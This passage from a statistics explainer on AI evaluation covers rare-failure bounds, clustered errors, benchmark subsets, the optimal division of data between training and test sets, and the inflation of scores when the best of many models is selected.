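Pairing also cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 in the 40 comparisons. Several popular calculators return the number of examples per model for separate test sets. Kotawala warns that multiplying this number by one minus the correlation to correct for pairing gives half the right answer (515 instead of 1,028 in the paper's example).

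### Rare failures

The usual interval doesn't work for a model that makes no mistakes on the test, because the estimated standard error is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

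To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates that engineers must meet for safety-critical parts, with one limit for parts in occasional use and another for parts that run continuously. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, sorts parts into four safety integrity levels, with 4 for the highest risk. The table also shows how much failure-free testing the 3/n rule would require.

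| Level | Maximum failures per use | Clean uses needed | Maximum failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

They also give a target of one failure in 100 million driving hours for road vehicles and one in a billion flight hours for each key aircraft component. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than eight years without a failure to show that it meets the road target, and the manufacturer couldn't change the software in that time.

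Goldman and Tsotsos contrast these targets with the best ImageNet classifiers, whose five guesses still all miss the right label about 1% of the time. The comparison is harsh, as they partly acknowledge, because a misread image need not cause an accident and other parts of the car may catch the mistake. Two independent checks that each miss one hazard in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million, and 30,000 trials without a miss could support the figure for each check. But fog might make both checks fail at once, in which case they wouldn't be independent.

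Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs. They also found a way to use fewer runs. When they changed the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make roughly 100,000 versions of each, failures clustered in a few versions. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came when a fraction in the question was 2/7.

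One testing program runs a first batch, notes which values cause failures and samples those values more often. It then weights the results to undo the uneven sampling, so a failure on an input drawn 50 times as often as normal counts as 1/50 of a failure. This cut the number of runs by a factor of 156 in the best case, while the saving in other cases ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. The more precise estimates also separated models that would look the same on an ordinary test. On one problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

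The idea resembles accelerated testing, in which engineers put parts under extra stress so that they fail sooner. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that this can work for image models, because engineers have to know why a part fails before they can extrapolate from the stress test, and nobody knows that for a neural network. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by learning from the failures themselves. However, their method requires some failures to learn from and inputs that can be generated with known probabilities, which photographs of streets don't have.

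Neither method helps if the trials don't match the conditions of use. After 30,000 trials in sunshine without a failure, a tester still has no bound on the failure rate in snow.

### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume independent examples. The 2,000 brain scans of 200 patients were worth as little as 200 independent scans, and benchmark questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong.

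Clustered standard errors account for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the tester multiplies the two scores' distances from the average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both below. The tester adds up these products, multiplies the sum by 2/n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of that figure is the clustered standard error. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

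| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

When the groups are about the same size, a simpler formula gives the loss:

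design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation between scores in the same group. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

Repeated runs of the same task form groups too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 runs per model were equivalent to between about 38 and 195 independent runs. More runs of each task would have helped little, so the experimenters needed more tasks.

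When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the benchmark couldn't separate rose from four of nine to six. The models in one pair were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap, but the lead came mostly from certain subjects, so the corrected figure was 13,621 questions.

The correction is appropriate if the claim is about all the subjects someone might ask about, because it treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of them. If the claim is only about those 14, every test set would include all of them, and a lead in a few subjects is a real part of the average. The uncorrected count of four is then closer to the truth.

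Few developers reported any of this in 2024, when Miller wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from most question-and-answer benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3 report was an exception, but Miller thinks its intervals for reading tests were too narrow because they ignored the grouping of questions by passage. The *evalci* (2026) library now computes clustered errors and power, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered formulas to more than two models.

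### Stratified and spread-out samples

Grouping can also help a tester who controls how many examples come from each group. Take the classifier that is right for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones, with half the population in each group. A random test set may happen to contain too many older patients, which lowers the score. A stratified sample with exactly half from each group avoids this error.

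The variance of a random sample's score is 0.85 × 0.15 / n, or 0.1275/n. Stratifying leaves only the variation within the groups, (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 2n, or 0.1175/n, so the team needs about 8% fewer records for the same precision. Taking two thirds of the records from older patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict, and then weighting the two groups equally raises the saving to 17%. The gain grows as the groups differ more. If the classifier were right for 99% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, taking equal numbers from each group would save about a third.

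Another approach is to spread the test points over the data, so that no two are nearly the same. This is like stratifying into as many small groups as there are test points. It works when similar inputs tend to get similar scores, because a second example close to the first would add little information. The gain depends on choosing a measure of similarity that tracks how difficult inputs are for the model.

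### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Running a language model on every question of a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that give nearly the same score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject. On some widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. *Scales++* (2025) reports predicting full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 0.25% of its questions, with an average error of 3.2%. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) found subsets of three benchmark collections that preserved the ranking of models.

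Many of these methods group questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, then keep one question from each group. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, 2025) tested four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling, using the results of several hundred models. They looked for the smallest gap between two models' scores at which a subset ranked the models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

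With ten questions, even the best method could rank models only if their scores differed by about 3 points on MMLU and 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Most methods needed a gap of about 15 points on BIG-Bench Hard. From about 250 questions, simple random sampling did about as well as the more sophisticated methods, and all of them could rank models about 2 points apart. Even at smaller sizes, the method that spread its questions evenly had no consistent advantage over random sampling.

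Yauney and colleagues need only 250 questions for a two-point gap, while the power table calls for thousands, because they use a looser standard. They count a subset as reliable if it puts the better model ahead four times out of five, which a coin toss would do half the time. That takes a gap of 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a significant result with 80% power, so it requires about one-eleventh as many questions. The looser standard is reasonable for discarding weak versions of a model during development, but not for announcing that one model is better than another.

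Subsets are most likely to misrank models with similar scores. Among 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were at most 5 points apart, and subsets of 25 questions couldn't rank those pairs reliably. A subset can preserve the ranking of a varied collection of models and still not show which of the top two is better.

They can also fail on new models, because the selection relies on past models' mistakes. *Scales++* calls it a fragile assumption that future models will fail on the same questions. Ling and colleagues note that the advantage over random sampling may shrink when a new model is much stronger, and they find no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark.

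The size of a test set should be stated as a number of questions, because the same percentage gives different margins of error on benchmarks of different sizes. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, drew stratified subsets of their 4,000 questions, ten times at each size, and recommend using at least 30%. That is 1,200 questions, and at 78% accuracy a random sample of that size reproduces the full score to within about 2 points. For a benchmark of 300 questions, 30% would be only 90, and the margin would be about 7 points.

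The subsets' scores varied less as the subsets grew, and not at all at 100%, because every subset was then the whole benchmark. But the 4,000 questions are themselves a sample of what someone could ask about water engineering, so the full score still has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

A smaller test set is sometimes better than the full one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that some subsets with fewer than half the questions separated models more clearly than the full benchmarks did, relative to the random variation in each model's score during training. The developers wanted to use small models to predict which training choices would work best in large ones. Ling and colleagues treat a benchmark with its flawed questions removed as a new benchmark that needs its own validation. A subset that exactly reproduces the full benchmark's score also reproduces the effect of any wrong labels,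 leaked questions or unrepresentative sampling in the original.

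## Dividing a fixed dataset between training and test

When a team can't collect more examples, a larger test set means a smaller training set. How much this raises the model's error depends on its learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled examples, and a classifier trained on t of them has an error rate of

error = 0.05 + 2/√t

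Suppose a classifier's error falls as a power law in the number of training examples, and that it would still get 5% of cases wrong with unlimited data. If its error were 7.0% with all 10,000 examples of a dataset in training, more data could remove at most 2 percentage points. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews evidence that well-behaved learning curves often follow a power law or an exponential, though some have more complicated shapes.

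| Training examples | Test examples | Error of the trained classifier | 95% interval (points) | Typical distance of the score from 7.0% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | 7.1% | ±2.2 | 1.15 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 7.1% | ±1.6 | 0.82 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 7.2% | ±1.1 | 0.63 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 7.3% | ±1.0 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.8% | ±0.7 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 9.5% | ±0.6 | 2.49 |

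If the team starts with 8,000 training examples and moves 3,000 of them to the test set, the error rises from 7.2% to 7.8% and the interval narrows from about ±1.1 points to ±0.7. Moving another 3,000 raises the error by 1.6 points and narrows the interval by only 0.1 points.

Whether the first move is worthwhile depends on which classifier the team releases. If the team releases the one it tested, users get an error rate 0.6 points higher so that the team can estimate that rate better. If the team retrains on all 10,000 examples after testing, users get the classifier with the 7.0% error rate however the data was split, and the split affects only how well the test score estimates that 7.0%. The last column measures this by combining the sampling error with the bias from testing a classifier trained on fewer examples. It is lowest with about 7,500 training examples.

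### Estimating the accuracy of the final classifier

Dobbin and Simon, in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers* (2011), chose the same aim as the last column. They worked on classifiers that tell types of disease apart from the activity of thousands of genes, often with only 100 or 200 patients. They assumed that researchers would train the final classifier on every patient, and looked for the split whose score is closest to that classifier's accuracy. The average squared distance has three parts:

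- **A, the variation between training sets.** Different random training sets of the same size produce classifiers with different true accuracies.
- **V, the sampling error of the test.** It grows as the test set shrinks.
- **B, the squared bias.** A classifier trained on some of the patients is usually less accurate than one trained on all of them.

They found that A is usually small, B dominates when the training set is small, and V dominates when the test set is very small.

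To see how the best split varies, they simulated patients with 22,000 genes each, of which 1, 10 or 50 differed between the two classes by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations per gene. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting. The table gives some of the results.

| Patients | Informative genes | Difference per gene (standard deviations) | Accuracy with all patients in training | Best training size |
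|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.5 | 86% | 170 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.0 | 94% | 130 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 69% | 150 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 52% | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 91% | 80 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 78% | 40 |

When accuracy can't rise much above 50%, as in the fourth row, training on more patients doesn't help, so nearly all patients should go into the test set. At the other extreme, with 50 genes that differ by two standard deviations, any training size from 20 to 190 out of 200 patients works equally well. Smaller datasets generally need a larger training share, because the minimum number of patients a classifier needs to learn from is a larger fraction of the dataset.

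Dobbin and Simon concluded that putting two thirds of the patients in the training set is close to optimal when there are at least 100 patients and a classifier trained on all of them is right more than 85% of the time. On a real dataset of 240 lymphoma patients, where accuracy was about 96%, the best split put 150 in training and 90 in testing. Using two thirds for training instead would have added only 0.1 points to the typical error of the accuracy estimate.

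The two-thirds rule did worse on harder problems. For a set of 131 brain tumours, where accuracy was 83%, the best split put only 40 patients in training. Compared with that split, training on two thirds of the patients added 2.2 points to the typical error, and training on half added 0.8. Accuracy on that dataset stopped improving after about 40 training patients, so the rest were more useful for testing.

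The rule depends on the accuracy that researchers are trying to measure, so Dobbin and Simon recommend estimating the best split from the data. Their program divides the dataset at random 1,000 times for each training size, averages the errors, and fits a smooth learning curve to the averages. They first tried a power law but found that it often fitted badly, so they let the data determine the curve's shape. However, the end of that curve is already an estimate of the error with every patient in training, which is what the split was meant to help researchers estimate.

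Dobbin and Simon still see two advantages in a single split. It avoids methods that reuse the data, which many journals and reviewers distrust because researchers have often misused them, and it lets a neutral party keep the test set locked away until the end. For datasets of about 50 patients, though, they advise against it. The best division is typically 40 patients for training and 10 for testing, and even if a classifier gets all ten test patients right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 69% to 100%.

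The objective also does not account for the quality of the classifier built from the training set. Training on 40 of 131 patients makes sense only if the researchers will later retrain on all 131.

### The square-root rule

In *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, Joseph (2022) looks for a split that makes the measured error both small and stable. The derivation uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the model's p parameters. Suppose a team trains the model on n rows and tests it on m. The noise, which is the part of the outcome that no model can predict, has variance σ².

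1. The measured squared error is σ²(1 + p/n) on average, because estimating each parameter from limited data adds about σ²/n.
2. From one test set to another, the measured error varies with a variance of about 2σ⁴/m.
3. Joseph minimizes the average of the squared measured error, which equals its squared mean plus its variance. For large datasets this is about σ⁴(1 + 2p/n + 2/m).
4. Let γ be the test share of N rows, so that n = (1 − γ)N and m = γN. The best split then minimizes p/(1 − γ) + 1/γ.
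5. The minimum is where p/(1 − γ)² = 1/γ², or (1 − γ)/γ = √p.

The ratio of training to test data should be √p : 1, where p is the number of parameters. That gives 50:50 for one parameter, 80:20 for 16 and 90:10 for 81. The total number of rows cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a thousand rows as for a million.

Teams that also need a validation set to choose between models can apply the rule twice. With 16 parameters, they set aside 20% of the data for testing and then 20% of the remaining 80% for validation, which gives a training, validation and test ratio of 64:16:20. For p parameters, the ratio is p : √p : (√p + 1). Joseph checked the two-way rule by simulation, with 10,000 random datasets per setting, and the best split was close to the predicted one even with ten rows.

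People rarely know how many parameters the right model has. Joseph suggests fitting a large linear regression to the whole dataset, using a standard criterion to discard the features that don't help, and counting the parameters that remain. On a dataset of concrete strength, this left 41 parameters, which gave a test share of 13.5%. Joseph rounded this down to 10% because the real relationship probably needed more terms.

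The split ratio affected how the methods ranked on that dataset. Across 30 splits at 90:10 and 30 at 50:50, kernel ridge regression did best at both ratios, but random forests and Gaussian process regression swapped ranks. All four methods had larger errors at 50:50. Joseph sees these results as a reason to compare methods at the optimal ratio. A simpler reason to prefer 90:10 is that the team will train the chosen method on all the data, and 90% is closer to that than 50%.

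The rule's weakness is its objective. Squaring the measured error combines the quality of the model with the stability of the score, and the algebra determines their weights regardless of how much each matters to the team. The objective also hardly changes with the split. With 10 parameters and 10,000 rows, it is 1.0035 σ⁴ at the best split, 1.0044 σ⁴ at 50:50 and 1.0042 σ⁴ at 90:10, so a team would lose almost nothing by Joseph's own standard if it ignored the rule.

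It is also unclear how to apply the rule to neural networks. For a network with a million parameters, it would leave only 0.1% of the data for testing. Joseph argues that the effective number of parameters may be much smaller, because training methods constrain most of them. That is plausible, but the derivation covers only linear regression.

### Measuring the noise level

Dubbs (2021), in *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory*, also studies linear regression but minimizes the average squared gap between the measured error and the noise variance σ², and calls this gap the integrity metric. The mathematics in the paper is elaborate, but Joseph's formulas lead to nearly the same answer. Subtracting σ² from the measured error before squaring leaves about

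σ⁴ × ( (p² + 2p)/n² + 2/m )

The cost of a small training set now shrinks with the square of n, while the cost of a small test set shrinks only in proportion to m. A modest training set is therefore enough, and the rest of the data should go into the test set. Setting the derivative to zero gives n³ = (p² + 2p) × m². For large datasets this becomes

n ≈ (p² + 2p)^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

which is the leading term of Dubbs's exact result. With 10 features, Dubbs's more precise formula puts about 38% of 1,000 rows in training, 20% of 10,000 and 5% of a million.

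*Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression* (Dubbs, 2025) extends this to ridge regression, a common variant that penalizes large weights. The first two terms of the formula stay the same and do not depend on the strength of the penalty. Dubbs expects the same rule to hold for linear models generally, but not necessarily for neural networks or tree-based methods.

The 2021 paper also tests the formula on six public datasets, comparing its average test error with the error from training on half or three quarters of the rows. On the two datasets with the fewest rows per feature, the formula put more than 85% of the rows in training and gave the lowest error. On one of these, with 372 rows and 107 features, training on only half the rows nearly quadrupled the error. On the other four datasets, training on three quarters of the rows gave a slightly lower error than the formula. These results neither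 refute nor support the formula. Dubbs never aimed for the lowest error, and nobody can check how close each score came to the true noise level, which is unknown for a real dataset.

A more basic objection is that σ² is the noise level, not the model's true error. The 2025 paper describes the integrity metric as the gap between a model's measured error and its true error, but the formula uses σ² in place of the true error. A model's score on fresh test data is right on average for that model, whatever the size of the training set, so the metric includes the model's own error as if it were measurement error.

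Analysts who want to know the noise level, for example to find out how predictable an outcome is, don't need a test set for linear regression. They can fit the model to all N rows and divide the sum of squared errors by N − p. Under Dubbs's assumptions, this standard estimate is unbiased and more precise than a score from any split.

### Why the answers differ

For 10,000 rows and 10 features, Joseph's rule puts about 7,600 rows in training and Dubbs's formula puts about 2,000. The two agree about how regression behaves. The table shows what the team gets from each split when the noise level is 1.

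| Training rows | Test rows | Model's average error | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,600 | 2,400 | 1.0013 | 0.029 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.0050 | 0.016 |

Going from 2,000 to 7,600 training rows lowers the model's error by less than 0.4% but makes the score almost twice as noisy. Lower error directly improves Joseph's objective, because squaring 1 + p/n gives a term of 2p/n. The integrity metric depends on the model's excess error only through its square, and 0.005 squared is only 0.000025.

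The best split depends as much on the shape of the learning curve as on the objective. Dobbin and Simon aimed for a score close to the accuracy of the model trained on all the data. That aim gave a best training size of about 7,500 rows for the classifier with the error curve 0.05 + 2/√t, but it gives about 1,900 for this regression. The regression's ten weights are easy to learn, so a model trained on 1,900 rows is almost as good as one trained on 10,000, and the other rows are more useful for testing.

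A team that will retrain on all its data has good reason to adopt Dobbin and Simon's aim. A team that will use the tested model itself has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a narrower interval, and none of the three objectives accounts for that tradeoff.

### Earlier scaling laws

In the 1990s Isabelle Guyon and Michael Kearns worked on the related problem of how much data to hold out for validation, which is used to choose between models. According to *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997), both found that the best share to hold out is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. In simple cases the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, so a model with four times as many parameters would need about half the held-out share.

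Amari and colleagues found the same scaling for held-out data used to decide when to stop training a neural network. With 100 parameters, their formula holds out 7% of the data, while Joseph's rule holds out 9%. Amari and colleagues also found that when the examples greatly outnumber the parameters, stopping early helps less than training on fewer examples hurts.

The derivation in Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, shows where such laws come from. A team wants to choose how many parameters d its model should have. It trains one model of each size on part of its N examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the held-out share γ. Three things contribute to the chosen model's error:

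error ≈ (best possible error with d parameters) + √( d / ((1 − γ)N) ) + √( log N / (γN) )

The middle term is the cost of fitting d parameters to a limited training set. The last is the cost of choosing between models with a limited held-out set. Kearns's main example is a function on the line from 0 to 1 that switches between "yes" and "no" across s equal segments, so that s measures how complicated the target is. The best share then satisfies

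γ/(1 − γ) = (log N / s)^(1/3)

With 10,000 examples, γ is 52% for s = 10, 34% for s = 100 and 19% for s = 1,000. This example has a cube root where the summary by Amari and colleagues has a square root, but in both, more complicated models need a smaller held-out share.

Kearns warns against taking the exact percentages seriously, because the derivation simplifies several constants. The choice matters little for simple targets. In experiments with 5,000 examples, 30% of them deliberately mislabeled, holding out any share between 10% and 50% was nearly optimal when the target's complexity, s, was 10. For s = 100, holding out half was clearly too much. A share of about 10% worked well for all three values of s in the experiments, which is useful because teams rarely know how complicated their target is. In a comparison of methods for choosing models, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues explain more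 generally that holding out data substantially increases error only if the learning curve changes sharply between the reduced training size and the full one.

Similar laws appear in other settings, including the estimation of covariance matrices, which describe how each pair of variables, such as share prices, moves together. *Optimal Data Splitting for Holdout Cross-Validation in Large Covariance Matrix Estimation* (Lamrani, Bongiorno and Potters, 2025) calculates the best split exactly for one family of these matrices. The ratio of training to test data in that split grows with the square root of the number of variables.

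Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value, using held-out data to set the width of the range. Users have mostly treated the split between training and held-out data as fixed. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that 50:50 is not generally optimal, because the best split depends on the learning algorithm. It suggests finding the split by experimenting on small subsamples, which takes less computation than training repeatedly on the whole dataset.

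### The 80:20 custom

The most common ratio, 80:20, does not come from any of these results. Joseph traces its justification to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of effects come from 20% of causes. The principle has nothing to do with estimating a model's accuracy, and Joseph calls the ratio "just a thumb-rule". Under the square-root rule, 80:20 is right for a linear model with 16 parameters.

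*PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to use published AI models without programming, still gives 80:20 and 64:16:20 as the conventional splits and notes that there is no consensus. Recommendations in the research literature that Joseph reviews also vary. One paper recommends 25% to 50% for testing and another recommends half, while in two analyses the test share rises towards 100% as the dataset grows.

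Some researchers try several ratios and keep the one with the highest test scores. This is a poor way to choose a split, because scores usually rise with more training data and a small test set can be easy by luck. *A Sampling Strategy Benchmark for Machine-Learning-Based Seismic Liquefaction Prediction* (2025) tested seven types of model that predict whether an earthquake will make soil behave like a liquid. All seven scored highest at 80:20 and lowest at 50:50, so the study adopted 80:20 as optimal. But all seven scored lower at 90:10 than at 80:20, despite having more training data. The likeliest explanation is that the test examples at 80:20 happened to be easier, which would have raised every model's score.

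### Why the test share can shrink as data grow

Reserving a fixed percentage for testing can waste data when the dataset is large. Alpha Cephei (2010), a speech-recognition company, described a script that always reserved 10%, and so set aside seven hours of a 70-hour dataset. The test set took a very long time to process, and the measured error stabilized long before the end.

The precision of a test estimate depends on the number of test examples, not their share of the dataset, so a larger dataset needs a smaller test share to get a confidence interval of the same width.

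Yet under the formulas, the best test share can rise, fall or stay constant as the dataset grows, depending on how quickly the model improves with more training data. In Dobbin and Simon's objective, the sampling variance falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset. If the removable part of the model's error falls as 1/t^α with t training examples, the squared bias falls as 1/N^(2α). When α is above one half, as in linear regression, the bias falls faster than the sampling error and the best test share rises, while an α below one half makes the share fall. The curve 0.05 + 2/√t has an α of exactly one half, so its best test share stays near 25% at every dataset size.

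The formulas differ from common practice because they assume every gain in precision is worth having. With a million examples and the same curve, the best test share would be about 24%, or 240,000 examples, for an interval of ±0.09 points, which is more precise than most teams need. If ±0.4 points is enough, a team can test on 10,000 examples, and removing them from training raises the model's error by only about 0.001 points. Once the test set is large enough to detect the differences the team cares about, including those within the smallest group it reports on, every further example can go into training.

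The textbook section *Data Splitting* similarly states that a uniform guideline is extremely difficult to give, and that the choice of split matters less once the training set has "enough" examples.

### Dividing labels between training a model and correcting it

Sometimes the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than to build a model. For example, a company might want to know the average rating that experts would give its products, and use a model's predictions in place of ratings it can't afford to collect. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) work out how to divide a limited number of human ratings in this case.

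Suppose there are n items with human ratings and a very large number without. The method has three steps:

1. Train the model on s of the rated items.
2. Use the model to predict ratings for all the unrated items, and take the average.
3. Compare the predictions with the human ratings on the other n − s items, and add the average difference to the result.

The n − s items left out of training work like a test set, except that the team uses the measured error to correct the estimate instead of just reporting it. The correction removes the model's bias on average, so only random error remains. Its variance is about V(s)/(n − s), where V(s) is the variance of the model's mistakes after training on s items. Training on more items makes V(s) smaller but leaves fewer items for the correction.

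Ye and colleagues tested this on a public collection of wine reviews with expert ratings from 80 to 100. The model was a small neural network that predicts the rating from a language model's numerical representation of the text. They measured V(s) at different training sizes and found that a power law fitted it closely:

V(s) = 11.06 / s^0.318 + 2.17

Minimizing V(s)/(n − s) with these numbers puts 10.3% of the 10,000 ratings into training. In tests of shares from 5% to 95%, the interval was narrowest at 10% and almost as narrow anywhere between 5% and 20%. Training on more than about 70% of the ratings, as the conventional 80:20 split does, gave a less precise estimate than averaging all 10,000 human ratings without a model.

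The best training share falls as the number of ratings grows, from about 14% of 1,000 to 7% of 100,000. It falls because of the constant 2.17, the part of the variance that training cannot remove. Without that constant, the best share would be 24% at every dataset size.

Ye and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives by drawing 300 random samples at each size. The table gives the typical error in rating points.

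| Method | 1,000 human ratings | 10,000 human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Model trained on all the ratings, no correction | 0.325 | 0.076 |
| Language model without extra training, then correction | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Model trained on some of the ratings, then correction | 0.072 | 0.022 |

Putting every rating into training gave the worst result, because no ratings were left for detecting that the model's predictions were too low on average. The combined method reduced the variance by 48% to 54% compared with averaging the human ratings, so it needed about half as many ratings for the same precision.

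Ye and colleagues fitted the power law on a separate set of 10,000 rated reviews, which they don't count in n or in the saving. A team without such a set would have to estimate the curve from a few small training runs. The experiments suggest that this would lose little precision, because the variance changes slowly near the best split. Much of the saving comes from the correction step, which works with a language model that has had no extra training. This simpler method was just as good at 1,000 ratings, but at the larger sizes the extra training lowered the variance by a further 11% to 22%.

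Ye and colleagues also trained the network to minimize the variance of its errors instead of the usual average squared error, because the method's correction removes any constant error. This lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42% compared with ordinary training. Subtracting the average rating from the training data before ordinary training gave most of the same benefit, shrinking the difference to between 0.5% and 2.4%.

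## The validation set and repeated use of held-out data

The formulas for dividing data between training and testing assume that a team has one model to test. Usually it has many, and it keeps the one that scores best on held-out data. That model's score on that data is too high on average, so the team needs either fresh examples to test it on or a good estimate of the bias.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

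Suppose a team trains 100 models that are each right for exactly 80% of the population, with independent errors, and scores them all on the same 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring model would therefore score about 83% on these examples, but only about 80% on new ones.

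In general, if z is the average height of the best of k draws from a standard normal curve, then

inflation ≈ z × √( a(1 − a) / n )

The table shows the inflation for models with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Equally good models | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

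The number of models matters less than you might expect. Testing 100 times as many raises the inflation by only about half.

Selection inflates the best model's score most when all the candidates are equally good. If their true accuracies instead have a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 on 1,000 examples would score about 86% and have a true accuracy of about 84%. Its score is inflated by less than two points, and the model is four points better than the average candidate, so the selection was very useful.

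### Similar models inflate the score less

Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same examples, and as in any paired comparison, only the examples on which they differ affect which of them wins. With d again as the share of examples that only one of two models gets right, the formula for equally good models becomes

inflation ≈ z × √( d / (2n) )

For independent models with 80% accuracy, d is 32% and the formula gives the same three points as before. If each pair of models differs on 15% of the examples, the score of the best of 100 models is about 2.2 points too high. If each pair differs on 5%, which is plausible for versions of one model with slightly different settings, the score is 1.3 points too high.

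Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that a pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. They also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, gives 257,397 models of average accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models.

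### Choosing the wrong model

An inflated score does no harm if the team only wants to pick a model, because only the ranking matters then. The more serious risk is that the top-scoring model is worse than one the team rejected. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They looked for it in seven public collections of tuning experiments, in which a program tries many settings (hyperparameters) for a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the lowest validation error.

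Their measure, relative overtuning, divides the loss by the improvement that tuning could have achieved. Suppose the starting settings have a true error of 20%. At one point in the search, the leading settings have a true error of 15%, but the program ends up with settings whose true error is 16%. It has lost one of the five percentage points it could have gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final settings are worse than the starting ones.

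About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could barely improve the test result. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

Holding out yet another set for the final choice, an obvious remedy, made the chosen models worse in an earlier study cited by Schneider and colleagues. The study covered a standard classifier tuned on 118 datasets. The loss of training and validation data presumably outweighed the benefit of better choices. Reshuffling the split between training and validation data for each new setting did help.

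### Dividing held-out data between validation and test

To choose between two candidates, a team can use the looser standard of Yauney and colleagues, that the better model comes out ahead four times out of five. The number of validation examples is then

n ≈ 0.71 × d / g²

where g is the true gap. With models that differ on 10% of examples, that is about 180 validation examples for a two-point gap, 710 for one point and 2,800 for half a point. More candidates make the task harder. If the best model leads 19 equally good rivals by one point, the team needs about 3,900 examples to pick it four times out of five.

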